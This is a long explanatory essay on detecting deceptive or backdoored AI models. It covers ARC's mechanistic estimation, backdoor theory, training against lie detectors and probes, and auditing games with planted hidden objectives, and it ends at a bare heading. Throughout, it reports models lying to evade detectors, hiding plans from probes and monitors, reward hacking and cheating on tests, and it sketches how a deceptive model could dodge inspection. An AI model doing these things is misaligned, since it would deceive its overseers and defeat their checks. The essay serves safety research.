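Tracking more orders of cumulants makes the algorithm more accurate on wide networks but slower. For a network of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach an error of about ε, when ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mostly used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

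At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of ten million, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

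The results on rare events matter most for worst-case claims. Wu and colleagues changed the final step so that the network's output was 1 only if a value exceeded 3, which made the average output the small probability of that happening. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. That many samples would almost always include no cases above 3. The algorithm beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

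Researchers can estimate some very rare behaviour of a whole network from its weights, at least if the weights are random. The contest that ARC runs with the competition site AIcrowd also uses random networks, partly because the published methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC announced a total prize pool of at least $100,000. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the current phase are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026.

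### Why training makes estimation harder

A random network has no learned mechanisms. If the network is wide, its activations are close to Gaussian, and the deviations from Gaussian that matter most are the low-order ones that the algorithm tracks. Training can make particular high-order deviations important.

Suppose A and B are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and C is A × B. Any two of the three are independent, so all the averages and covariances are the same as if the three were unrelated. An algorithm that uses only averages and covariances would therefore estimate the chance that all three are +1 as 1/8. The true chance is 1/4, because C is always +1 when A and B are. Similarly, ten neurons can be related even when any nine of them look unrelated. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10^17 groups of ten, so an algorithm can't track them all and has to have a way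 to select the ones that matter.

ARC proposes supplying this knowledge as advice, which a second algorithm would update after every training step. ARC compares the whole plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights, and updating the advice would be the inductive step. ARC expects that step to be much harder.

A few attempts have involved training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked well, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the network stops being random. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used averages and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC reported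 substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer of weights is trained.

None of these comes close to handling a trained language model. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation worked on small trained transformers, but it is not mechanistic in ARC's stricter sense, because it needs samples of their activations and assumes that unseen behaviour follows the same pattern.

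### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

ARC can beat sampling on the random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, which have about 330,000 weights, but can't yet match sampling on a trained network with 432 weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the smaller network is recurrent, meaning it reuses the same weights as it reads a sequence. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder even when their weights are random. Still, the contrast shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain.

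The 432-parameter network belongs to ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained models released in January 2026. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. If x_t is the current number and h_t is the network's memory, the calculation is

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

scores = W_oh h_n

The three W matrices contain all the weights, and the position with the highest score at the end is the network's answer.

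To judge an explanation, ARC asks how well it predicts the network's accuracy and how much computation it needs, compared with sampling. For a claim of full understanding, ARC uses a stricter test called surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, so a coincidence with a chance of 1/2 costs one bit and one with a chance of 1/2,048 costs 11. The total is

total surprise = surprise in the steps of the explanation + surprise that remains after the explanation

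ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Roughly, if one in 2^40 random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained network, training did 40 bits of optimisation. A good explanation should account for the network's success without relying on more coincidences than training could have produced. A long list of unexplained facts about the weights will fail this test, even if every fact is correct.

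The smallest network in the family has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores always has the form

a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1, with a_0 and a_1 both positive

The values of a_0 and a_1 depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four regions, the sign of the difference is always right. In the other two, a_0 and a_1 are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in a thin wedge where the two numbers are nearly the same. The size of the wedge gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate.

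The costs in surprise are:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Check the signs of ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Check which of a_0 and a_1 is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that they are nearly equal in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, but has not measured this.

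This explanation also supports a worst-case claim, which hardly any explanation of a larger model does. The argument covers every possible pair of numbers, so it shows that the network can fail only when the two are within about 0.05% of each other, and it rules out rare triggers elsewhere. Sampling would show how often the network fails but would give much weaker evidence about where.

Checking each region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network gets deeper with each number in its input. The next model that ARC studied has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries so that one check could replace several. Their method was roughly as efficient as sampling, and they think they more or less fully understand the model, though they are less sure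 than with the smaller one.

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and correctly identifies the second-largest 95.3% of the time. ARC has explained part of it. One neuron approximately holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one, and another holds the amount by which the most recent number raised that maximum. Two others each approximately calculate the maximum with one particular earlier number left out, minus the latest number. A fifth approximately calculates the full maximum minus the latest number. Leaving out one number at a time is a sensible approach because the second-largest number is the maximum of the numbers left after removing the largest. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

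The handmade network shows one way to solve the task, but not how the trained network solves it. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade version. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC therefore can't turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

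ARC has challenged others to find a method that matches sampling at estimating this network's accuracy. This is hard because sampling estimates accuracy very well. With only 10,000 runs, its typical error would be about 0.2 percentage points. To keep a method from succeeding through a lucky guess, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over many altered versions of the network. It would consider success a major research breakthrough.

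Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network, including how several neurons reflect the time since the largest number appeared. They did much of this by observing the network on chosen inputs, but a mechanistic estimate requires deducing such relationships from the weights. Nobody appears to have published a solution as of early October 2026.

### What these methods would still need

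Explanations that follow every neuron grow too fast, so another option is to describe a network at a coarser scale. Physicists do this for matter with renormalisation, which replaces fine details with a few larger quantities and tracks which details still matter. They can predict the pressure of a gas, for example, without following each molecule. Scale-aware interpretability, a research agenda from February 2026, proposes applying similar ideas to networks and limiting how much the omitted details could affect the result. Such limits would be hard to obtain for a possibly deceptive model, because a rare trigger is a fine detail with a very large effect. A gas is predictable partly because its molecules don't coordinate to produce such effects.

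The same concern appears in ARC's programme. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the goal of breaking a model into simple pieces that can't "conspire", which in practice means pieces whose contributions are uncorrelated. But it also says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and give it to an estimator, and that continued failure to produce good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

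The methods would also need a suitable distribution of inputs. To detect a deceptive model, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every input the model might meet in use at least a small probability. This would avoid having to construct a perfectly realistic test, but the probability of misbehavior could become extremely small. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 40 independent yes-or-no details all match real use. A distribution that chose each detail at random would match them all about once in a trillion inputs, so the estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero on a trained model.

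Real inputs don't follow a simple formula, so developers would have to learn about them from samples. ARC considers this acceptable because inputs such as people's requests for homework help, unlike the model, haven't been through training that might have taught deception. Developers could therefore sample real inputs to learn which are likely and still reason mechanistically about what the model would do with them. ARC has spent little time on this so far.

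Finally, somebody has to define catastrophe precisely enough for an algorithm to estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton point out that a formal definition can be broader than it sounds. For instance, "the model writes code with a bug" could mean that GPT-4 reports a bug when asked to check the code. The algorithm would then estimate how often GPT-4 reports a bug, so GPT-4's mistakes would affect the estimate.

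False alarms matter more as the true event gets rarer. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, and real catastrophes occur once in a billion, about 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms will be false. Training the model to lower the estimate would then mostly teach it to avoid harmless outputs that look suspicious. Wu and Hilton therefore call for a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. The definition also has to include every outcome that people would regard as catastrophic, since the estimate covers nothing else.

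## What changes if the model's internals work against inspection?

An inspection is harder to trust if gradient descent or the model itself has shaped the weights in a way that defeats it. If developers train on an inspection tool's output, gradient descent will produce weights that exploit the tool's errors, even though it has no aim of hiding anything. A deceptive model might reason about how people will inspect it and adjust its thinking to match. Developers can avoid the first problem by keeping the tool out of training, but that doesn't stop a deceptive model from reasoning about inspection.

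### Which is the harder adversary?

Suppose a probe measures deception by comparing the model's activations h with a fixed direction w, and developers penalise the score

s = w · h

If the model represents a deceptive plan as a vector u, the plan adds w · u to the score. Training can lower this by removing the plan, or by turning u until it is at right angles to w, so that w · u = 0. Both changes lower the score by the same amount. If later layers adjust to read the plan from its new direction, the model behaves exactly as before, but the probe no longer responds to the plan. If the plan also helps the model do well on the rest of the objective, training may well favour hiding it.

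Hubinger still expects a deceptive model to be a harder adversary than gradient descent, which is a simple search whose steps researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model may be at least as intelligent as a person, and it could evade inspection without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts. For example, it could decide to behave well, and not to reconsider, until something very strange happened, and store that decision in a database. An inspection during normal use would then find very little, because the model wouldn't be thinking about deception. Developers might be able to keep the details of their tools out of the training data, but they would struggle to hide the tools' existence from a large language model.

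He compares this to lie detection in people. He guesses that people could learn to fool any lie detector built with today's neuroscience, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can see far more of a model's neurons than of a person's, but a model may have more control over its own thinking than a person does.

Hubinger also gives two reasons why gradient descent might be the harder adversary. It has more direct access to the model's internals than the model does, and training generally uses far more computation than running the finished model. These reasons seem strongest when the tool's output is part of training, since gradient descent then gets feedback on the tool at every step. A model that never sees the tool's output has to guess which thoughts would trigger the tool. Training against the tool could also help a deceptive model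 by reinforcing a way of thinking that the tool happened to miss, even if the model had never planned it.

### How training weakens a clean result

The earlier hypothetical inspection caught 95% of deceptive models, never raised a false alarm, and left a 1.2% chance that a passing model was deceptive. Now suppose developers train against it in five rounds. Each round hides 12% of the deceptive models that the inspection could still catch, and makes none of them honest. The catch rate falls to 0.95 × 0.88^5, or about 50%. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are deceptive, and 100 of those now pass along with the 800 safe ones. The chance that a passing model is deceptive is

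100 / (100 + 800) ≈ 11%

This is nine times the original figure, but developers who measured the catch rate before training would still believe the figure was 1.2%. The drop in alarms from 190 to 100 might even encourage them.

It is pessimistic to assume that training makes no model honest. If a share q of models is deceptive after training, and the inspection catches a share c of those, then

chance that a passing model is deceptive = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)]

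With c at 50%, training would have to reduce q from 20% to about 2.4% to bring the chance back to 1.2%. Training against an inspection could therefore be worthwhile if it removed nearly all of the deception, even if it made the inspection much less reliable.

Developers can't tell from the number of alarms how many deceptive models the inspection misses. A hundred alarms per 1,000 models could mean that 200 models are deceptive and the inspection catches half of them, so 11% of passing models are deceptive. It could also mean that about 105 are deceptive and the inspection still catches 95% of them, so only about 0.6% of passing models are deceptive. To tell the two cases apart, developers need some other way to find deceptive models, ideally one that training hasn't affected.

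Keeping the inspection tool out of the training objective reduces this pressure but may not remove it. Developers who try several training methods and keep the one that triggers the fewest alarms are also selecting for models that evade the tool, though much more slowly than gradient descent would.

### What a malicious trainer can hide

The strongest theoretical results against inspection concern backdoors. A backdoor is a modification that changes a model's behavior only on inputs containing a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn how to alter a few unimportant digits in their applications to get approved.

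They proved two main results, which differ in how much the bank can see:

- If the bank can only run the model, the company can plant a backdoor in any model at all. The bank can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the bank can see the whole network and the training data, the company can still plant an undetectable backdoor, but the proof covers only certain training methods. One is Random Fourier Features, an older method that trains a simple model on top of randomly chosen features. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random features, under a different assumption.

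The result for a bank that can see everything is the one that matters for interpretability. "Undetectable" here means that for every inspection a computer could carry out in a reasonable time,

| P(it flags a backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model) | is negligible

An inspection that flags 1% of clean models will therefore flag almost exactly 1% of backdoored ones. Passing it is no evidence of safety, so a bank that thought a backdoor was 20% likely before the inspection should still think so afterwards. This holds for any efficient interpretability tool, including future ones. The company can plant the backdoor by controlling only the random numbers that the algorithm uses, without interfering with the data or the algorithm.

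The results also affect claims about every possible input. Suppose a training method always produces models that no slight change to an input can fool. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, there is also a model that slight changes can fool on every input, and no efficient inspection can tell it from a model they can't fool.

The bank could also defend against a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and ask for proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application before running the model, which disrupts a trigger that depends on small, precise changes. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are, and a company that knew about the noise could design a trigger to survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that signature-based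 backdoors can persist when the bank trains the model a little further.

Later work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others goes further in removing backdoors without detecting them. According to the summary in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender only has to produce answers that are accurate on average, and can do so efficiently for functions that are close to linear or to a polynomial. For some classes of function, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Language models are much more complicated than any of these functions.

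### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues consider a defender with an easier task. Instead of judging a model in advance, the defender looks at one input as it arrives and decides whether it is a trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
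4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on one rare input and present either as the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

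The VC dimension d of the class is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers, and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. For neural networks, d is roughly comparable to the number of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, whereas they are harder to catch by testing a model on random inputs.

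This is because the defender can work out what the original function would have done. Suppose d is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. The defender trains a new model on about 10,000 random inputs, labelled with the suspect model's answers. There is about a 1% chance that the backdoor affects any of these inputs. If it doesn't, the labels match the original function's answers, and with the best learning method, the new model mispredicts those answers at most about 1% of the time. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the suspect model disagrees with the vote.

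The exact version of this defence takes exponential time. Whether a defender can succeed in a reasonable time depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues proved that defence is feasible for any class that is feasible to learn. For the class of all reasonably sized Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, they proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This proof assumes that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

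They also found a defence that examines the mechanism. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When every input is equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep is reached about once in a million inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a thousand gets that deep. Suppose a backdoor affects no more than one input in a trillion, or about 1 in 2^40. If the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least 1 in 2^(k + k*) inputs, so k + k* must be at least 40. The original depth is almost always below 20, so the backdoored depth is almost always above 20. The defender can therefore detect a likely trigger by checking how deep the current input goes, without running the tree on any other input.

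We may not be able to do the same in a neural network by looking for components that behave unusually. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which a logical formula has a backdoor triggered by only one combination of inputs. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, that is about one combination in a billion. The attacker can rearrange the formula so that each gate still receives every pattern of its own inputs at least an eighth of the time. No gate then does anything unusual when the trigger arrives, even though the combination of inputs across the gates is extremely rare. A defender might need to rewrite the formula to reveal the backdoor, and doing that in a neural network would require a good deal of understanding.

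### How much of this applies to ordinary training?

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu, considers what these theorems imply for a model that becomes deceptive in ordinary training. The analogy treats training as the attacker, a model that is safe everywhere as the original function, and the deceptive model as the backdoored function. The trigger is an input that convinces the deceptive model it is no longer in training. An unrestricted attacker will always win, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

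The game assumes a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own careful reasoning about its situation, so the reassuring theorem doesn't carry over directly. One of its conditions, that ε is small enough, probably still holds, because training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved on more than a tiny share of training inputs. But the defence requires training new models on the suspect model's answers, and those might become deceptive for the same reasons. Their vote would then match the suspect model's answer, and the defence would miss the misbehaviour.

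The discouraging theorems also depend on conditions that ordinary training lacks. Nobody running an honest training process chooses its random numbers to hide a backdoor, and ARC thinks training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic obfuscation in the proof. But a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and most networks remain largely unreadable even though nobody tried to hide anything in them. Under their assumptions, the theorems rule out an efficient inspection method that works on every possible model, but they don't show that inspection would fail on the models that training produces.

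*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) supports this distinction. It studies attackers who install a backdoor only by adding labelled examples to the training data. If training teaches the model which inputs are triggers, the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule for recognising them, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it to recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the defender can't recover it this way, but the attacker can't install it by adding training examples either.

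Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same general form. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard. This is fairly good evidence that training on examples doesn't produce cryptographically hard triggers by accident.

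It is less helpful against a deceptive model because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. These might come from past incidents, but there are none for Hilton's 2032 model before 2032. A capable model might also not need examples to have a trigger that is hard to find. It could choose the factors of RSA-2048 as its trigger and check them by multiplying. Kaneko's result is about recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

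Defences that don't require detection carry over poorly to deceptive models. Checking that a trainer followed the agreed procedure would catch a dishonest trainer, but a model that became deceptive through honest training would pass the check. Adding noise to the input is also unlikely to help, because the evidence that triggers bad behaviour, such as signs that the year is 2032, might be spread across the whole input.

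ARC sees more promise in mechanistic defences, which might detect when the mechanism that recognises real use becomes active. Developers would then have to block the output before it had any effect. Developers can also observe the whole of training, an advantage that the defender in the theorems lacks. In the proof about Boolean circuits, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily spot the trigger, and ARC suggests that records of training might play a similar role to the key. This agrees with Hubinger's view that researchers may have to watch a deceptive model form in order to understand it.

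### The cost of finding circuits

Inspection can be hard even when the model's internals don't work against it. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour may in principle have to compare a huge number of subsets of components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, under standard assumptions, many versions of this problem are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, and some remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do. They also found that some more modest questions about circuits can be answered efficiently. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their analysis, is an attempt to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

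These intractability results are weaker than the cryptographic ones because they show only that no efficient method works on every network. A problem can be intractable in this sense because of a few strange cases, whereas cryptography needs problems that are reliably hard when generated at random. Most trained networks might still be easy. But the results do suggest that researchers shouldn't expect a fast algorithm that always finds the right circuit, and adversarial models are the most likely to be hard cases.

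### Training with a lie detector

Experiments can show what happens when a tool's output does enter training. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the conversation. In one example, an executive asks an app's AI whether anything unusual has happened lately. The conversation shows that the AI recommended unsuitable content to children, and one answer admits this while the other denies it. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the data to detect the lies, then used it to help score the rest.

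The scoring imitated reviewers who prefer a pleasant lie to the truth unless someone warns them about it. A lie the detector missed earned 2 points, a truthful answer earned 1, and a lie the detector caught earned −1. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model.

The results depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies ended up lying in 8% of its answers, while another trained with a detector that caught 57% lied in 93%. The lying rate changed abruptly at a catch rate of around 70–75%.

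A short calculation shows that these models were exploiting the detector's errors, not just gambling. If a model lied without knowing which lies the detector would catch, and the detector caught a share c of them, its average score would be

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

Truthful answers always earn 1, so lying at random earns more only if c is below one third. With c at 57%, lying at random would earn about 0.3 on average. The model nevertheless learned to lie almost all the time, because it found kinds of lies that the detector usually missed.

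Undetected lies still earned the most points when the detector caught 95% of lies, so the incentive to lie remained. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the scoring model, which learned from the detector's verdicts, had seen too few undetected lies to reward them reliably. The models' honesty therefore seems to have depended on training failing to find the highest-scoring strategy. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which could weaken this protection, but they found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. When they used a stronger scoring model, the trained models generally lied more.

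A stronger penalty for drifting from an earlier, more honest version of the model also made honesty more likely. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak, but the rate fell towards zero as the penalty increased. Using DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of existing answers and doesn't let the model try out its own, helped too. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, probably because they had little chance to discover what fooled the detector.

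The experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn to change its internal representations to evade a detector. The detector always read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could fool it only by changing the wording of its answers. If the detector had read the trained model's own activations, training could also have changed how the model represents lying so that the detector missed it. These results don't show whether that would be harder or easier than changing the wording.

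Cundy and Gleave cite some evidence of success on other problems. Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, by using a probe for it when choosing among a model's answers. But Cundy and Gleave also cite work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The reasoning changed to avoid setting off the monitor. Written reasoning isn't the same as activations, but people fear that activations would change in the same way.

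### Should interpretability signals enter training?

In early 2026 this became a dispute about Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools. Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and announced a research programme to control what models learn in training. Its *intentional design* compares current training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers mostly find out afterwards what they have got. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, describes the programme's aim as shaping what a model learns and how it generalises.

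Critics called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". In *goodfire and training on interpretability*, Satya Benson raised the standard objection that optimising against an interpretability method eventually degrades it, and asked whether Goodfire was managing the risk properly. One commenter took no view on Goodfire but argued that some AI designs could safely connect interpretability to a reward. They compared this to compassion, which they attributed to an innate reward function in the human brain.

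Neel Nanda defended research in this area the next day, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be much easier to specify with internals. For example, developers might want to reward a model for behaving well for the right reasons and not because it knew they were watching, but they couldn't tell the two apart by its behaviour alone.

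Nanda also thinks the danger depends on how developers use the internals during training. They could train on the gradient of a probe's score, which gives precise information about how to change the weights to break the probe, or they could use the score only as a reward, without that information. They could also remove an unwanted concept from the activations during training, so that the model learns to do the task without it. He expects this sort of intervention to work best when the model has another good way to do the task, because training usually finds the easiest solution. The intervention then only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn, which is a much lower standard than being unbreakable.

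Nanda worries more about retraining the probe regularly, perhaps every 100 steps, than about training against a fixed one. If the model moves its representation of deception to evade a fixed probe, developers can probably train a new probe afterwards. If they keep replacing the probe during training, they may eventually produce a model that no simple probe can read. A commenter disagreed, arguing that each new probe carries roughly the same risk as the one before. Nanda replied that the risks add up because repeated retraining puts pressure on the model's overall readability. His explanation is plausible, but he offers it as a guess to test.

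The objection he takes most seriously is that developers should keep interpretability as a held-out test, using it to check a model but never to train it. A commenter explained that if developers train against bad behaviour, they can still check the model's written reasoning, and if they train against that, they can still check its internals. If they train against the internals too, they have nothing deeper left to check.

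Nanda replied that there are many ways to read a model's internals, and breaking one doesn't necessarily break the others. If a simple probe fails, a more complicated one might still work. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be an important test, since he doesn't know of any lie detector he trusts.

This disagreement is largely about how independent inspection tools are of one another. Suppose developers train against one probe until it catches nothing, and keep a second probe, which catches 95% of deceptive models, out of training. If the second probe still works as well as before, the chance that a passing model is deceptive remains 1.2%. If learning to evade the first probe also halves the second's catch rate, the chance is about 12%, and developers would have no obvious sign that the second probe had weakened. Researchers have trained small models to evade activation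 monitors they had never encountered, so keeping a tool out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work.

Nanda agrees that finding out how often this happens should be a priority, and thinks other researchers could easily test for it even if a company didn't. The commenter is less reassured, and expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment. Nanda expects adoption to be slow because large companies would find it difficult to change their training systems, but another participant estimates that the changes would take a few days at most.

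## What have audits of models with hidden properties found?

Developers can count an inspection's misses only if they know which models have the fault. Auditing games, which Olah and then Hubinger suggested, provide that knowledge because a red team hides a property in a model and a blue team then tries to find it. Most of the models in recent games are model organisms, which are language models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, usually by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples).

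Auditors often find flaws in models that do little to hide them. They do much worse when a red team tries hard to defeat the audit, and tools that examine a model's internals haven't yet helped enough to offset this.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

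Four attempts are too few to measure a success rate. Even if the teams were equally skilled, their true chance of success could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. More attempts are hard to arrange because expert auditors are scarce and can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that audits a model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. The agent won the same game in 13% of attempts, and tended to stick to its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel, each starting afresh, and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

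The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it. This is good evidence that inspection can help an audit, although an outside auditor might not have the training data. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the agent may do worse on others.

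Anthropic built another agent to write tests for a behaviour specified in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the average is weak evidence of how well the agent handles the hardest cases. An agent that failed every run on three of 25 behaviours and succeeded on the rest would also score 88%.

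A red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. But it did this by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained four models to show each of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Two of the four learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. In each pair, they trained one model only on examples of keeping quiet, and used a method called KTO to train the other on confessions to avoid as well.

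An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
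| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with text. Text completion gets the model to continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling gets it to write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. All three can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it speaks as an assistant. They helped only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, its success rate was about the same as with ordinary chat.

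Honesty steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to make the model more honest. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

Whether tools that use a model's internals helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With KTO-trained models, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned from demonstrations and had KTO training. On those, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models a dangerous future model would resemble, but there is little reason to expect it to resemble the easy ones.

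Even a tool that finds the right evidence may not help the auditor. One easy model was sceptical of AI regulation. An auditing agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. If a tool surfaces the evidence in 90% of audits and the auditor understands it in half of those, 45% of audits succeed.

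All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent knows there is something to find. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor misses a behaviour, but not how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### A game with harmless suspects

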